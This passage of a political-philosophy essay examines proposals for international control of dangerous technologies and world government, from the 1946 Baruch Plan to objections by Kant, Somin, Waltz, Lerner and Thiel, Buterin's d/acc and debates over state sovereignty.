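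President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch presented a modified version of Acheson and Lilienthal's proposal in a speech reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority and gave it the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and said that no great power should be able to veto the punishment. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says automatic punishment went well beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

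Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. Acheson's committee had also left the date open, but Baruch's version was harder on the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, it began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the Americans gave up much. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway and lost little.

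Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months. At the time, only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto.

The veto became the main point of public dispute, although it probably mattered little. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that, whatever the voting rules, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war. Neither plan created a force that could have defeated such a power.

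The Soviet Union softened its position on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's files, which show that in November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By December, Gromyko had agreed that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on a veto over punishment.

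The Commission voted on 30 December. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that ten members approved the American principles, including the ban on vetoes, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Commission could only make recommendations, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

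The United States had refused to give up its bombs before controls were in place. It was rapidly demobilising its army and thought Soviet troops threatened Europe. The Soviet Union had refused to give up its veto, and Stalin almost certainly would not have given up a bomb. He had begun a crash programme to build one in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would have continued the programme, because Stalin understood that Truman would keep American weapons.

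Historians cannot learn much from these negotiations about whether two willing governments could have agreed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans had lost hope and were negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet side also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme. Even sincere governments would have had to decide which of them should become vulnerable first. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

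### Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable

Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, argued in 2003 that a world state will come even though governments now refuse it. One of his reasons is that weapons make war more destructive, while other inventions make larger states possible. His main reason is that people and nations want recognition, sometimes enough to sacrifice their security for it. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) summarise how he thinks this desire leads to a world state.

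Recognising others means accepting that they have rights and are distinct from oneself. A conqueror can refuse to do this, but holding people down takes a lot of resources, and respect from people he despises is worth little to him. Wendt concludes that only mutual recognition is stable. Once states recognise each other, they fight for smaller stakes, and their citizens lose interest in fighting. Rogue states can still threaten the peace, so the others form a system of collective security. But a member can leave, and the rest then have no guarantee that it will keep recognising them. Wendt argues that states and individuals will eventually want recognition as an enforceable right, which only a world state can provide. He guessed that this might take 100 to 200 years.

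The last step is the least convincing. Since 1945 dozens of peoples have sought recognition by leaving empires and founding sovereign states, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Wendt could treat this as an early stage, because he says that equal recognition between states comes first and that reversals may occur. But if both union and break-up fit the theory, it is hard to say what events in the next two centuries would count against it.

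### Who would control the asteroid defences?

In *Why a World State Is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, the political theorist Pavel Dufek (2019) replies to writers who wanted a loose network of states and agencies to protect the Earth from asteroids, a danger that no government creates. He argues that each country would be tempted to free-ride, and that voluntary funding could disappear if a populist leader decided that space was a waste of money. He therefore thinks a permanent defence would need a global tax and an authority able to punish those who did not pay. Even if 150 of 200 states could afford the system, he expects the rule that they must pay to break down once they saw the other 50 getting away with paying nothing.

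This part of the argument is weak, because asteroid defence is not a weakest-link problem. One rich country can protect everybody, and would presumably rather pay the whole bill than be hit. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and did not need a global tax to fund the mission.

Dufek's argument about control is stronger. Some proposed defences use nuclear explosives, and he thinks states would cooperate willingly only if an impartial authority controlled the explosives and could enforce the rules. Rivals might reasonably fear that a country able to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that without global institutions to build trust, a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction.

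Dufek acknowledges that if defence against extinction takes priority over everything else, local self-government has to yield whenever the two conflict. He adds that whoever could declare an emergency and use the weapons would in effect be sovereign, and since asteroids are always a threat, the emergency might never end. He doubts that such an authority could be democratic. He takes no position on whether a world state is desirable, and claims only that people who want this kind of defence should admit what it requires.

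### Three theories and a "world system of governance"

Jebari and Adler defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently if humanity survives the next few centuries. Critics have asked why the risk should fall. Jebari and Adler answer that a "world system of governance" will probably emerge, by which they mean a set of global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that members see as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. They find support for this in three theories of international relations.

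| Theory | What drives the change | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Fear of weapons that can destroy any state | A world state, or shared controls on the weapons |
| Constructivism | The struggle for recognition | Wendt's world state |
| Liberalism | Trade, international institutions and democracy | A union of states with no world state above it |

Jebari and Adler expect much of the benefit of a world government to come from ending rivalry between great powers, because rivals take risks they would otherwise avoid. The Soviet Union, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 its biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax. David Thorstad had objected that a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as the US government has now, because Americans already make up about 4 per cent of humanity.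 Jebari and Adler reply that the gain would come from removing arms races, not from making rulers care more. This reply works well for engineered weapons but is weaker for natural dangers such as supervolcanoes.

The three theories predict different things, so their agreement is less impressive than it first appears. Einstein wanted a government that held all offensive weapons and that no state could leave. The liberal theory predicts something like the European Union, whose members have their own armies and can leave, as Britain did. If such a union is enough, states can protect their people by cooperating, and the argument that they must accept a supreme authority fails.

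The evidence for the liberal route is also mixed. Jebari and Adler note that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But growth in trade does not establish that international authority has grown, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes serious democratic backsliding over part of the same period.

Even if a world state is coming, it might arrive too late. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same, it would reach 84 per cent over a thousand years. Over the two centuries that Wendt's world state might take to form, it would be

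1 − (5/6)² ≈ 31 per cent.

### Community and consent

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who wrote about international politics, disagreed with the advocates of world government. In *World Community and World Government* (republished in 2021), he argued that governments need an existing community, which they can improve but not create. Communities depend on mutual trust and on ties such as a common language, which a constitution cannot produce. He feared that a world government without such ties would have to hold its subjects together by authoritarian means.

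Einstein's own proposal shows why this worry is serious. His union, which no member could leave and which would keep atomic bombs to deter rebellious nations, would rely on force where loyalty was missing. Dufek defends the idea by observing that shared political institutions have historically helped build common identities, so community need not come entirely first. Some authorities also need less of it than others. People can probably tolerate an agency that runs uranium plants without feeling much kinship with its other members, but they would expect more kinship under a government that could tax them or send them to war.

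Realists make a simpler objection: states will not agree to a world government. An early sceptical article, *Problem of World Government*, remarked that advocates naturally preferred to discuss whether world government was desirable, since the United States and the Soviet Union were so unlikely to accept it. John Mearsheimer, a present-day realist, argues that powerful states use international institutions to pursue their own interests, so other states will not peacefully submit to them. He also thinks that oceans make it too hard for any one power to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler leave the first point to the liberals but answer the second by citing drones, cyber warfare and space-based forces. Their answer makes a world empire more plausible, which is itself a concern.

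If states will not consent to a common government, someone would have to force them. Rousseau thought that only a revolution could create a federation of Europe, and that it might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages. Einstein expected that if another world war came before states had agreed to a world government, the victor would impose one.

But states have sometimes consented to shared control. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel under a common authority. These were materials of war, as uranium was in 1946, and the French foreign minister Robert Schuman wanted to make another war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The circumstances were unusually favourable, since Allied troops still occupied West Germany and neither country had to fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union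 did, that the other would attack while the new authority was being built.

### Does the absence of nuclear war refute the argument?

More than 81 years have passed since the bombing of Nagasaki without another nuclear attack or a world government. Einstein said that war was sure to come as long as great powers were sovereign, but he declined to say when, so no number of peaceful years can prove him wrong. The lack of a timeframe also makes his prediction less useful, because a government needs some idea of how large the danger is before it gives up its army.

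The 81 years without nuclear war are some evidence of the size of the danger. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been only 0.95⁸¹, or about 1.6 per cent. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent, it would have been about 44 per cent, so avoiding war would not have been surprising. Yet a steady risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to a chance of about 63 per cent over a century. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that nuclear war was imminent in 1946, but only weak evidence against Einstein's long-run claim. It is even weaker evidence about engineered pandemics, where the attacker may have no country to retaliate against.

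Deterrence may well have prevented a war between the superpowers, so a defender of sovereign states could reply that it has protected people. But people who rely on deterrence are safe only as long as foreign leaders, whom they cannot vote out, choose not to attack. Einstein's world government would leave its subjects similarly dependent on the restraint of whoever controlled the only bombs.

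## The objection that a world authority could become an inescapable tyranny

If the world government Einstein proposed mistreated its subjects, no foreign power could help them and no foreign country could take them in. Immanuel Kant worried about such a state in the 1790s. Later critics have given other reasons to oppose one, and some argue that humanity can defend itself without a central authority.

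### Kant's "soulless despotism"

In *On the Common Saying* (1793), Kant wrote that constant wars would eventually drive states towards a common constitution, even against their will. But he feared that this kind of peace might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as he said had happened more than once in states that grew too large. In that case, states should form a federation with no single head. Two years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to one power that swallows the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's reach expands, and that "a soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and finally decays into anarchy. (Whether anyone may force a state into a union is a separate question, on which Kant also had views.)

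Scholars disagree about what Kant was objecting to. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only a world state created by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism. If they are right, Kant's argument would not apply to states that merged voluntarily. Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), replies that for Kant a state is despotic because of how its rulers govern now, whatever its origins. Kant conceded that civil society usually began with violence.

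Each of the two passages supports one side. The later one describes a single power overgrowing its neighbours, which sounds like conquest. The earlier one is hard to read as a complaint about annexation, because it describes a constitution that states enter when they cannot bear any more war.

Kant called a ruler despotic if he treated the public will as his own private will, for example by both making and carrying out the laws. He thought power tempted every ruler to do this. On Fang's reading of Kant, two things restrain rulers, and a world state would weaken the first and remove the second.

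Fang argues that a world state would weaken two checks on despotism. The first is public argument about politics, which people engage in partly out of love of honour and partly because their own interests are at stake. Fang expects most people to lose interest in a world state because its decisions would be too distant and abstract for them to see how they were affected. The second is competition between states. A ruler who wants a powerful state needs a rich one, and Kant believed that people do not create wealth without freedom. He wrote that the danger of war was the only thing that still moderated despotism in his day. Fang therefore concludes that even a voluntary, republican world state would be undesirable.

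Fang cites a review which found that people participate less in politics in larger municipalities. Turnout in elections to the European Parliament is also usually lower than in national elections. But national turnout is usually higher than local turnout, so interest does not simply fall as the community grows. Interest probably also depends on how much power voters think the body has, and a world government would have a great deal. The argument from competition is weaker. North Korea has powerful enemies and is still one of the world's most repressive states, and many governments have used the danger of war to justify censorship.

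Kant's prediction of anarchy also fits badly with the fear of an inescapable tyranny. If laws weaken with distance, a world despot would eventually lose control of the provinces. But Kant was writing when orders travelled by horse and ship. Fang points out that technology may make a huge territory easier to govern without making its people more eager to take part in politics. Such a despotism would be worse than the one Kant described, because it might not collapse.

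### Somin's case for keeping an exit

Many opponents of world government are nationalists. The law professor Ilya Somin, however, calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world and wants borders to be largely open. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, he says he opposes a world state because of these views.

He begins by arguing that nobody could leave a world state, so people would lose the option he calls voting with your feet. One ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. Someone who chooses where to live gets what she chooses, so she has good reason to learn about it first. Emigration has saved millions of people from oppressive governments, and the risk of losing businesses and skilled workers also gives governments some reason to treat them well.

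A world authority's subjects would have to rely on elections, if it held any, and Somin expects these to work worse than elections do now. Many Americans cannot name the three branches of their government. Voters everywhere would also have to judge the world state's policies in distant regions, so Americans, for example, would have to judge its policies in Africa and China.

Somin then considers the danger of crises, which fascist and communist movements used to seize power in Italy, Germany and Russia. Most people alive today have never lived in a long-established democracy. Even if a democratic world government had only a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be about 63 per cent, the same as for a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war. (Somin writes 37 per cent, but that is the chance that democracy survives.) The 1 per cent figure is only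 an illustration, and he thinks full totalitarianism is much less likely than not.

Somin worries most about how long such a regime could last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer countries in the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world regime would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. Dictators also die or lose power to plotters at home, but Somin cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who suggests that technology could make both less likely to end a regime. Rulers might live much longer, test possible successors for loyalty and use surveillance to find conspirators.

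Somin's argument about leaving is weaker in ordinary times than he suggests. Only about 4 per cent of the world's people live outside the country where they were born, and many of the others could not get a visa if they wanted one. He admits that a world government might abolish border controls and let people move between regions with different local laws, though he notes that many governments restrict movement even inside their own countries. But being able to leave matters most when a government starts killing its own people, because even one open border can then save many lives.

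Somin also denies that the world's main problems require a world government. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gases. Each is so large that an agreement to cut emissions would probably collapse without it, so none can expect to benefit without contributing. Countries have also protected the ozone layer through a voluntary treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

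Cooperation among a few major powers works only if they broadly agree on what they want. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were the only governments whose consent was essential for controlling atomic weapons, and they failed to agree. Major powers also cannot stop a dangerous pathogen from escaping in another country just by being careful themselves. They would have to persuade, pay or threaten that country, which takes influence but not a world state. Somin accepts that world government might turn out to be the only answer to some grave danger, but asks people to be much more sceptical of claims that it is.

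He thinks a world government could even make nuclear weapons more dangerous. Since 1945, governments have been afraid to use them partly because others might retaliate. A tyranny that owned all the bombs could destroy a rebellious city as a warning without fearing retaliation. Einstein wanted a world government to keep atomic bombs to deter rebels, so the objection applies to part of his plan as well as to its abuse.

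### A prize worth fighting over

Somin mostly assumes that a world government starts well and then goes wrong. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist scholar of international relations, did not think it would be impartial even at the start. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he observed that organisations put much of their effort into keeping themselves going, whatever their official purpose. A world government would likewise have its own interests. To protect states from one another, it would have to be stronger than any of them. But the stronger it became, the more each state would gain by capturing it, and the more each would fear that a rival might do so first. Waltz therefore expected the prospect of world government to lead states to prepare for a world civil war.

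The Atomic Development Authority would have faced a small version of this problem, so its designers planned to scatter its plants around the world. Doing this with an army or a police force is much harder, because somebody has to be in command.

Another law professor, Craig Lerner, doubts that a global body would be good at preventing catastrophes. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) takes its title from the Book of Genesis. After the Flood, people who share one language start building a tower to reach heaven. Lerner thinks they want, among other things, to be safe from the next disaster. God confuses their language and scatters them, and Lerner argues that humanity is better off divided.

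One of his reasons is that people in a single institution tend to come round to the same opinion. In the 1970s, for example, many climate scientists were worried about global cooling. Separate groups are more likely to try different ideas. If ten teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

Lerner expects the same people to do considerably worse in one large group. The calculation assumes that the teams do not all make the same mistake. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose booster rockets had spare seals that did not help because the cold could disable them all.

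Lerner's arithmetic is right for problems that need only one success, such as finding a vaccine. Independence has the opposite effect when one failure is enough to cause disaster. Suppose that 190 countries each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping their most dangerous viruses secure. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15 per cent. So it makes sense for many laboratories to look for cures, but much less sense to let every country set its own rules for storing viruses.

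Lerner also argues that national governments act more decisively because they answer to voters. He mentions NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, which the US Congress funds and oversees. His other main example, the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, is a poor one. The project was fast, but the government hid it from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

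Lerner's complaint about accountability is more convincing when he applies it to the phrase "global governance". Someone who proposes a world *government* has to say who may vote and how to count the votes. Lerner thinks that people who speak of "governance" often avoid these questions, which lets officials claim to act for a majority that nobody has consulted. A mission to save humanity might also make those officials more willing to trample on anyone who disagreed. He considers tyrannical global institutions a possible global catastrophic risk themselves, though he warns against exaggerating the danger.

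### Thiel's "Antichrist or Armageddon"

Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks people would agree to a world state out of fear. He usually says this in religious language, but the political claim does not depend on that language.

In *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel discusses two early twentieth-century novels about the Antichrist, the world tyrant of Christian prophecy. He thinks neither novel makes clear why everyone submits to the villain, who takes over by giving hypnotic speeches. Thiel argues that the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation, because people who are frightened enough of nuclear war, pandemics or AI will accept a surveillance state they would otherwise refuse. He describes the result as "a power with no check", because nothing would remain outside it. He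 compares it to East Germany with no escape, and guesses that taxes would be high.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe give examples of the same idea in *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), an essay for the religious magazine First Things. One is the 1946 propaganda film *One World or None*, which presented international control of atomic energy as a choice between life and death. Another is the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion and kills millions of people in New York, which frightens the United States and the Soviet Union into forming a world government.

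Thiel also believes that new technology keeps power divided. According to the Catholic Herald (2026), he reasons that technology creates new centres of power, so if people become too afraid to develop it, power will collect in one place. He adds in the interview that without economic growth, people could gain only at one another's expense and politics would become nastier and more totalitarian.

Thiel was blunter in four lectures in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he described the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Nick Bostrom as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. This is unfair to at least Bostrom, whose paper does not recommend a world government and favours slowing only dangerous technologies. Thiel also said that tax treaties, financial surveillance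 and sanctions are part of an existing "Antichrist-like system".

The theology is a separate matter. Thiel takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from the First Epistle to the Thessalonians, and notes that the Antichrist comes before Armageddon in the biblical accounts. His second essay with Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026), also in First Things, is almost entirely about religion. They argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and saw signs of the Antichrist in the theologian Hans Küng, who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic. The essay mentions "totalitarian peace and safety" but does not discuss regulation or treaties. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, says the essay portrays the Antichrist as a technology regulator, but that description is much closer to what Thiel said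 in his lectures.

An atheist could accept the political claim, and even a believer in the prophecy would need evidence that fear leads to world government. There is little so far. Many people were terrified of atomic war in 1946, but the Baruch Plan failed. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, frightened governments closed their borders. Fear does make people accept more power over their lives. Within two months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. But in all these cases the power stayed with national governments.

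Thiel says that people should worry about both dangers, but "way more" about a world state because nobody else does. Yet Kant, Niebuhr, Waltz and Somin all worried about it, and even Bostrom lists ways a world government could go wrong. If people were neglecting the danger, that would be a reason to study it, but it wouldn't show that the danger was greater than that of nuclear war.

Lichtenberg mainly objects that Thiel's argument makes debate impossible, because if the people who want to regulate AI are working for the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is sensible. Lichtenberg also observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who would restrict his companies. He mentions reports that Thiel has extended the charge to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

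Thiel's business interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they do not make them false. It is harder to answer the columnist Ross Douthat's suggestion, mentioned in Reason, that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology. Someone who fears a global surveillance state should presumably worry about who builds its tools as well as who signs the treaties.

Thiel accepts some international rules. In the interview, he accepts trade treaties as long as the negotiators do not believe in free trade and therefore bargain hard. But he gives no clear test for telling a harmless treaty from a step towards a world state. Somin comes closer to giving one. He approves of voluntary agreements that serve broad common interests, and worries more as institutions become more powerful and centralised.

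Before Thiel, the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, was also suspicious of any universal order. He identified such an order with the Antichrist and wanted several large blocs to hold it back. The Association of Catholics in Ireland's *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires* gives the natural reply that nations can limit their sovereignty and unite without creating a centralised world state.

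Thiel and Wolfe write that a Christian faced with the choice "Antichrist or Armageddon?" should answer "Neither" and hope for new miracles and technologies. They do not say which technologies. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he sees AI as the only promising way to avoid stagnation. But AI is also one of the dangers people want protection from.

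### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a third way much more specifically in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that help them protect themselves without giving anyone power over others. His examples include air filters, better vaccines and sewage tests for viruses to protect against pandemics, and encryption and mathematically verified software to protect against hackers.

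Buterin thinks that places that are easy to defend can stay free more easily. His example is Switzerland, where mountains discouraged invaders and probably helped the cantons keep governing themselves. Easier defence would also reduce the need for a world authority. For example, a country that filters the air in its buildings protects the people inside even if a neighbour stores its viruses carelessly.

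Huemer raised the obvious objection that attacking usually takes fewer resources than defending. Encryption is an exception, because each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try but adds almost no work for the defender.

Even where defence costs more than attack, defensive technology is more promising against small groups than against powerful states, because small groups have less to spend. Suppose defenders must spend $1,000 to counter every dollar an attacker spends. A superpower could easily bankrupt its rival, but an individual with $100,000 would force the defenders to spend only $100 million, which a rich country can afford. This reasoning is least reliable for a contagious pathogen, which copies itself.

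What matters with a pathogen is how many people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks if the average falls below one. Suppose the number is 3 without any protection, and that filters, masks and a partly effective vaccine each prevent 40 per cent of infections independently. The number falls to

3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65,

and the outbreak dies out, although none of the three measures was very good. If the number starts at 15, as it can for measles, the same measures bring it down only to about 3.2, and the disease keeps spreading. An attacker who could engineer a pathogen might aim for something closer to measles.

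Defences also need to be in place before the attack. Air filters in every school and office would take years to install, and people may not want to pay for protection against something that has never happened. Some weapons may have no good defence. For example, nothing on Buterin's list would save a city from Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin suggested that, besides defence, the world might need a way to pause AI development in an emergency. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies all signed their approval every week. Withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each approval would cover every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's computers and spare another's. But any one of the three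 could stop all the machines by refusing to sign.

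## National self-government, and whether a state may be bound without its consent

Under Buterin's scheme, a country's largest AI computers could stop because one of three international bodies refused to sign, even if that country had never agreed to the arrangement. Its citizens might object even to a wise decision that oppressed nobody. An adult whose parents choose her job loses something even if they choose well. People who value national self-government think a nation can lose the same thing, so they see sovereignty as a kind of freedom.

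The argument is strongest where citizens control their government. An outside body that overrules an elected parliament also overrules the voters. If it overrules a dictator, it is less clear what his subjects lose, since they were not making the decisions.

Franceschet (2001), in *Sovereignty and freedom*, finds liberals deeply divided over whether the sovereign state helps or hinders individual freedom. The state protects people from one another, but a government can turn the same power against them or send them to die in its wars. Philip Pettit responds by extending the idea of non-domination to states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a state that represents its people well should not be at the mercy of stronger states, corporations or bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Cécile Laborde, another republican philosopher, adds that strong states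 can dominate weak ones through unfair trade rules as well as direct threats.

### Rawls's "Law of Peoples"

The American philosopher John Rawls is best known for a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he applied the device to international relations, with parties who represent whole peoples and do not know how large, populous or powerful their own people is.

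Rawls thought peoples would agree on eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. Peoples are free, independent and equal. They keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and obey limits on how they fight. They also respect human rights and help societies too burdened to establish a decent government. Rawls wrote of "peoples" rather than "states" because he denied them two powers that states have traditionally claimed: to go to war whenever it suits them, and to treat their own population as they like.

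Rawls argued that the parties would reject a rule that maximised total welfare, because no people would agree in advance to suffer whenever another people gained more. But they would have little reason to reject a rule that everyone must lock up dangerous viruses. The burden is modest, and a people that does not know whether it will own the laboratory or live next door to it would probably want the rule. Rawls did not discuss such a case, but his reasoning suggests that peoples can be equal and still live under strict common safety rules.

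Rawls also wanted liberal countries to respect some countries that are not liberal. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that does not treat its citizens as equals but consults them, respects human rights and attacks nobody. He thought such a country should be a full member of the society of peoples, and that its people should decide its future for themselves.

Rawls said he was following Kant in rejecting a world state, which he expected to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars. Kleingeld objects in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that Kant's ideal was a world federation. She also points out that even just and peaceful peoples can disagree. Two democracies might honestly differ about whether a laboratory is safe, for example. Such a dispute may never end unless Rawls's confederation can enforce a settlement, and a confederation with that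 power has begun to turn into a federation.

### Many communities under common rules

The "international society" school, or English School, focuses more on how states already manage without a government above them. Its best-known member, Hedley Bull, distinguished a system of states from a society of states. States form a system once they trade and fight enough to affect one another, and a society when they also accept common rules. The Ottoman Empire, for example, fought and traded with European powers long before the two sides regarded each other as bound by the same rules.

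The most basic of these rules limit violence, require states to keep their promises and protect each state's territory. According to Hidemi Suganami, the school's central claim is that such a society produces considerable order and some justice. Its rules require little agreement about how to live, so a monarchy and a republic can both follow them. Michael Walzer, a philosopher outside the school, defends separate states for a related reason. He thinks some cultures and most orthodox religions need a degree of separation that a global state would not allow.

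Members of the school disagree about how much the common rules should demand. Pluralists prioritize order and the rights of states, while solidarists also want to enforce values such as human rights. According to an article in E-International Relations, Bull urged caution about the solidarist approach because its rules might not reflect a consensus among all states. This caution could do harm in a pandemic, since one unwilling government could hold up a rule that protects everyone. A pluralist could reply that protection from mass death is as basic a purpose as limiting violence. Andrew Hurrell, a later member of the school, doubts that states can return to the older pluralism, because technological and environmental change has made the problems too large. He argues that a stable and legitimate society of states would also have to give weak countries more power.

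### The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitan liberals such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge think Rawls should have put individuals rather than peoples behind the veil. They argue that only persons matter in the end, and that borders matter only because of what they do for persons. If individuals from the whole world chose the principles, none would know whether they would belong to a disadvantaged group in Kazanistan, so they would presumably insist on equal rights everywhere. Rawls answered that this approach assumes from the start that only liberal societies are acceptable, and would commit liberal countries to reshaping all the others.

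The cosmopolitan view makes it easier to justify overruling a state that endangers others, because people outside its borders count for as much as its citizens. But cosmopolitans must still give weight to self-government, because many people care a great deal about living under laws that their own community has made. Most cosmopolitan liberals also reject a centralised world state. Cosmopolitans and Rawls might therefore reach similar conclusions on a question such as laboratory safety, though a cosmopolitan would ask what individuals lose when others overrule their country, and Rawls would add that the people as a whole has a claim to respect.

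### Equality that came late

For much of the world, sovereignty is a recent achievement. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew studies the African and Caribbean leaders who won it in the twentieth century. She argues that empire not only excluded colonised peoples from international society but also admitted some of them on worse terms, which she calls unequal integration. Ethiopia, for example, had to promise to suppress slavery before it could join the League of Nations in 1923. Italy used the continued existence of slavery there to justify invading in 1935, and the League failed to save Ethiopia.

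The leaders Getachew studies expected formal independence to be too weak to end domination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, the remedy included strong states, regional federations and an economic order that redistributed wealth. This defence of sovereignty allows states to pool it, provided they do so as equals.

The legal scholar B. S. Chimni argues that the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are already parts of an emerging global state with "an imperial character", which serves powerful countries and international business at the expense of poor countries. Some Indigenous theorists extend the criticism to the sovereign state, arguing that a government that demands freedom from outside interference may itself be a colonial power over the peoples within its borders.

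The clearest example of unequal standing in the control of global risks is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and these are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections to verify this. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but more than half a century later they still have their weapons. India never joined, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

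States without nuclear weapons benefit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours give it up too. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers also had their weapons before it existed. But the arrangement gives weaker countries good reason to check any new treaty for similarly unequal obligations. If a treaty on dangerous pathogens let a few countries keep secret stores while inspectors searched everyone else's, governments could object to it without being careless about pandemics. They would be objecting that the rule did not bind everyone, so applying it equally would largely resolve their complaint.

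### Why Kant would not force states to join

Kant thought that people without a government may force one another to form a state. He argued that nobody is safe from a neighbour who refuses to live under common laws, so the others may require him either to join them or to leave them alone. It seems to follow that states may force one another into a federation, and in the 1780s Kant accepted this. By 1795 he had changed his mind, writing that states already have laws of their own and so have "outgrown the coercion of others".

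Kleingeld explains the difference by pointing out that people without a state have no legal order to lose, and Kant believed that even a bad one was better than none. A state forced into a federation does have a legal order to lose. The strongest members would probably write the new laws and might destroy a smaller country's free institutions.

Kleingeld doubts that this risk was Kant's whole reason. If it were, free republics could rightly force a dictatorship to join them, because its people would probably gain rights. Kant rejected this too. He thought a state should ideally be a union of people who make their own laws, and outsiders who choose a federation for them take that decision out of their hands. People who want to be rid of their dictator may not want to join this particular federation. Kleingeld observes that revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States all at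 times tried and failed to impose their own versions of republican or democratic government on other peoples.

When outsiders overrule a dictator, his subjects may lose the chance to decide for themselves what should replace him. This is a good reason not to absorb their country, but a much weaker reason not to take away one of his weapons.

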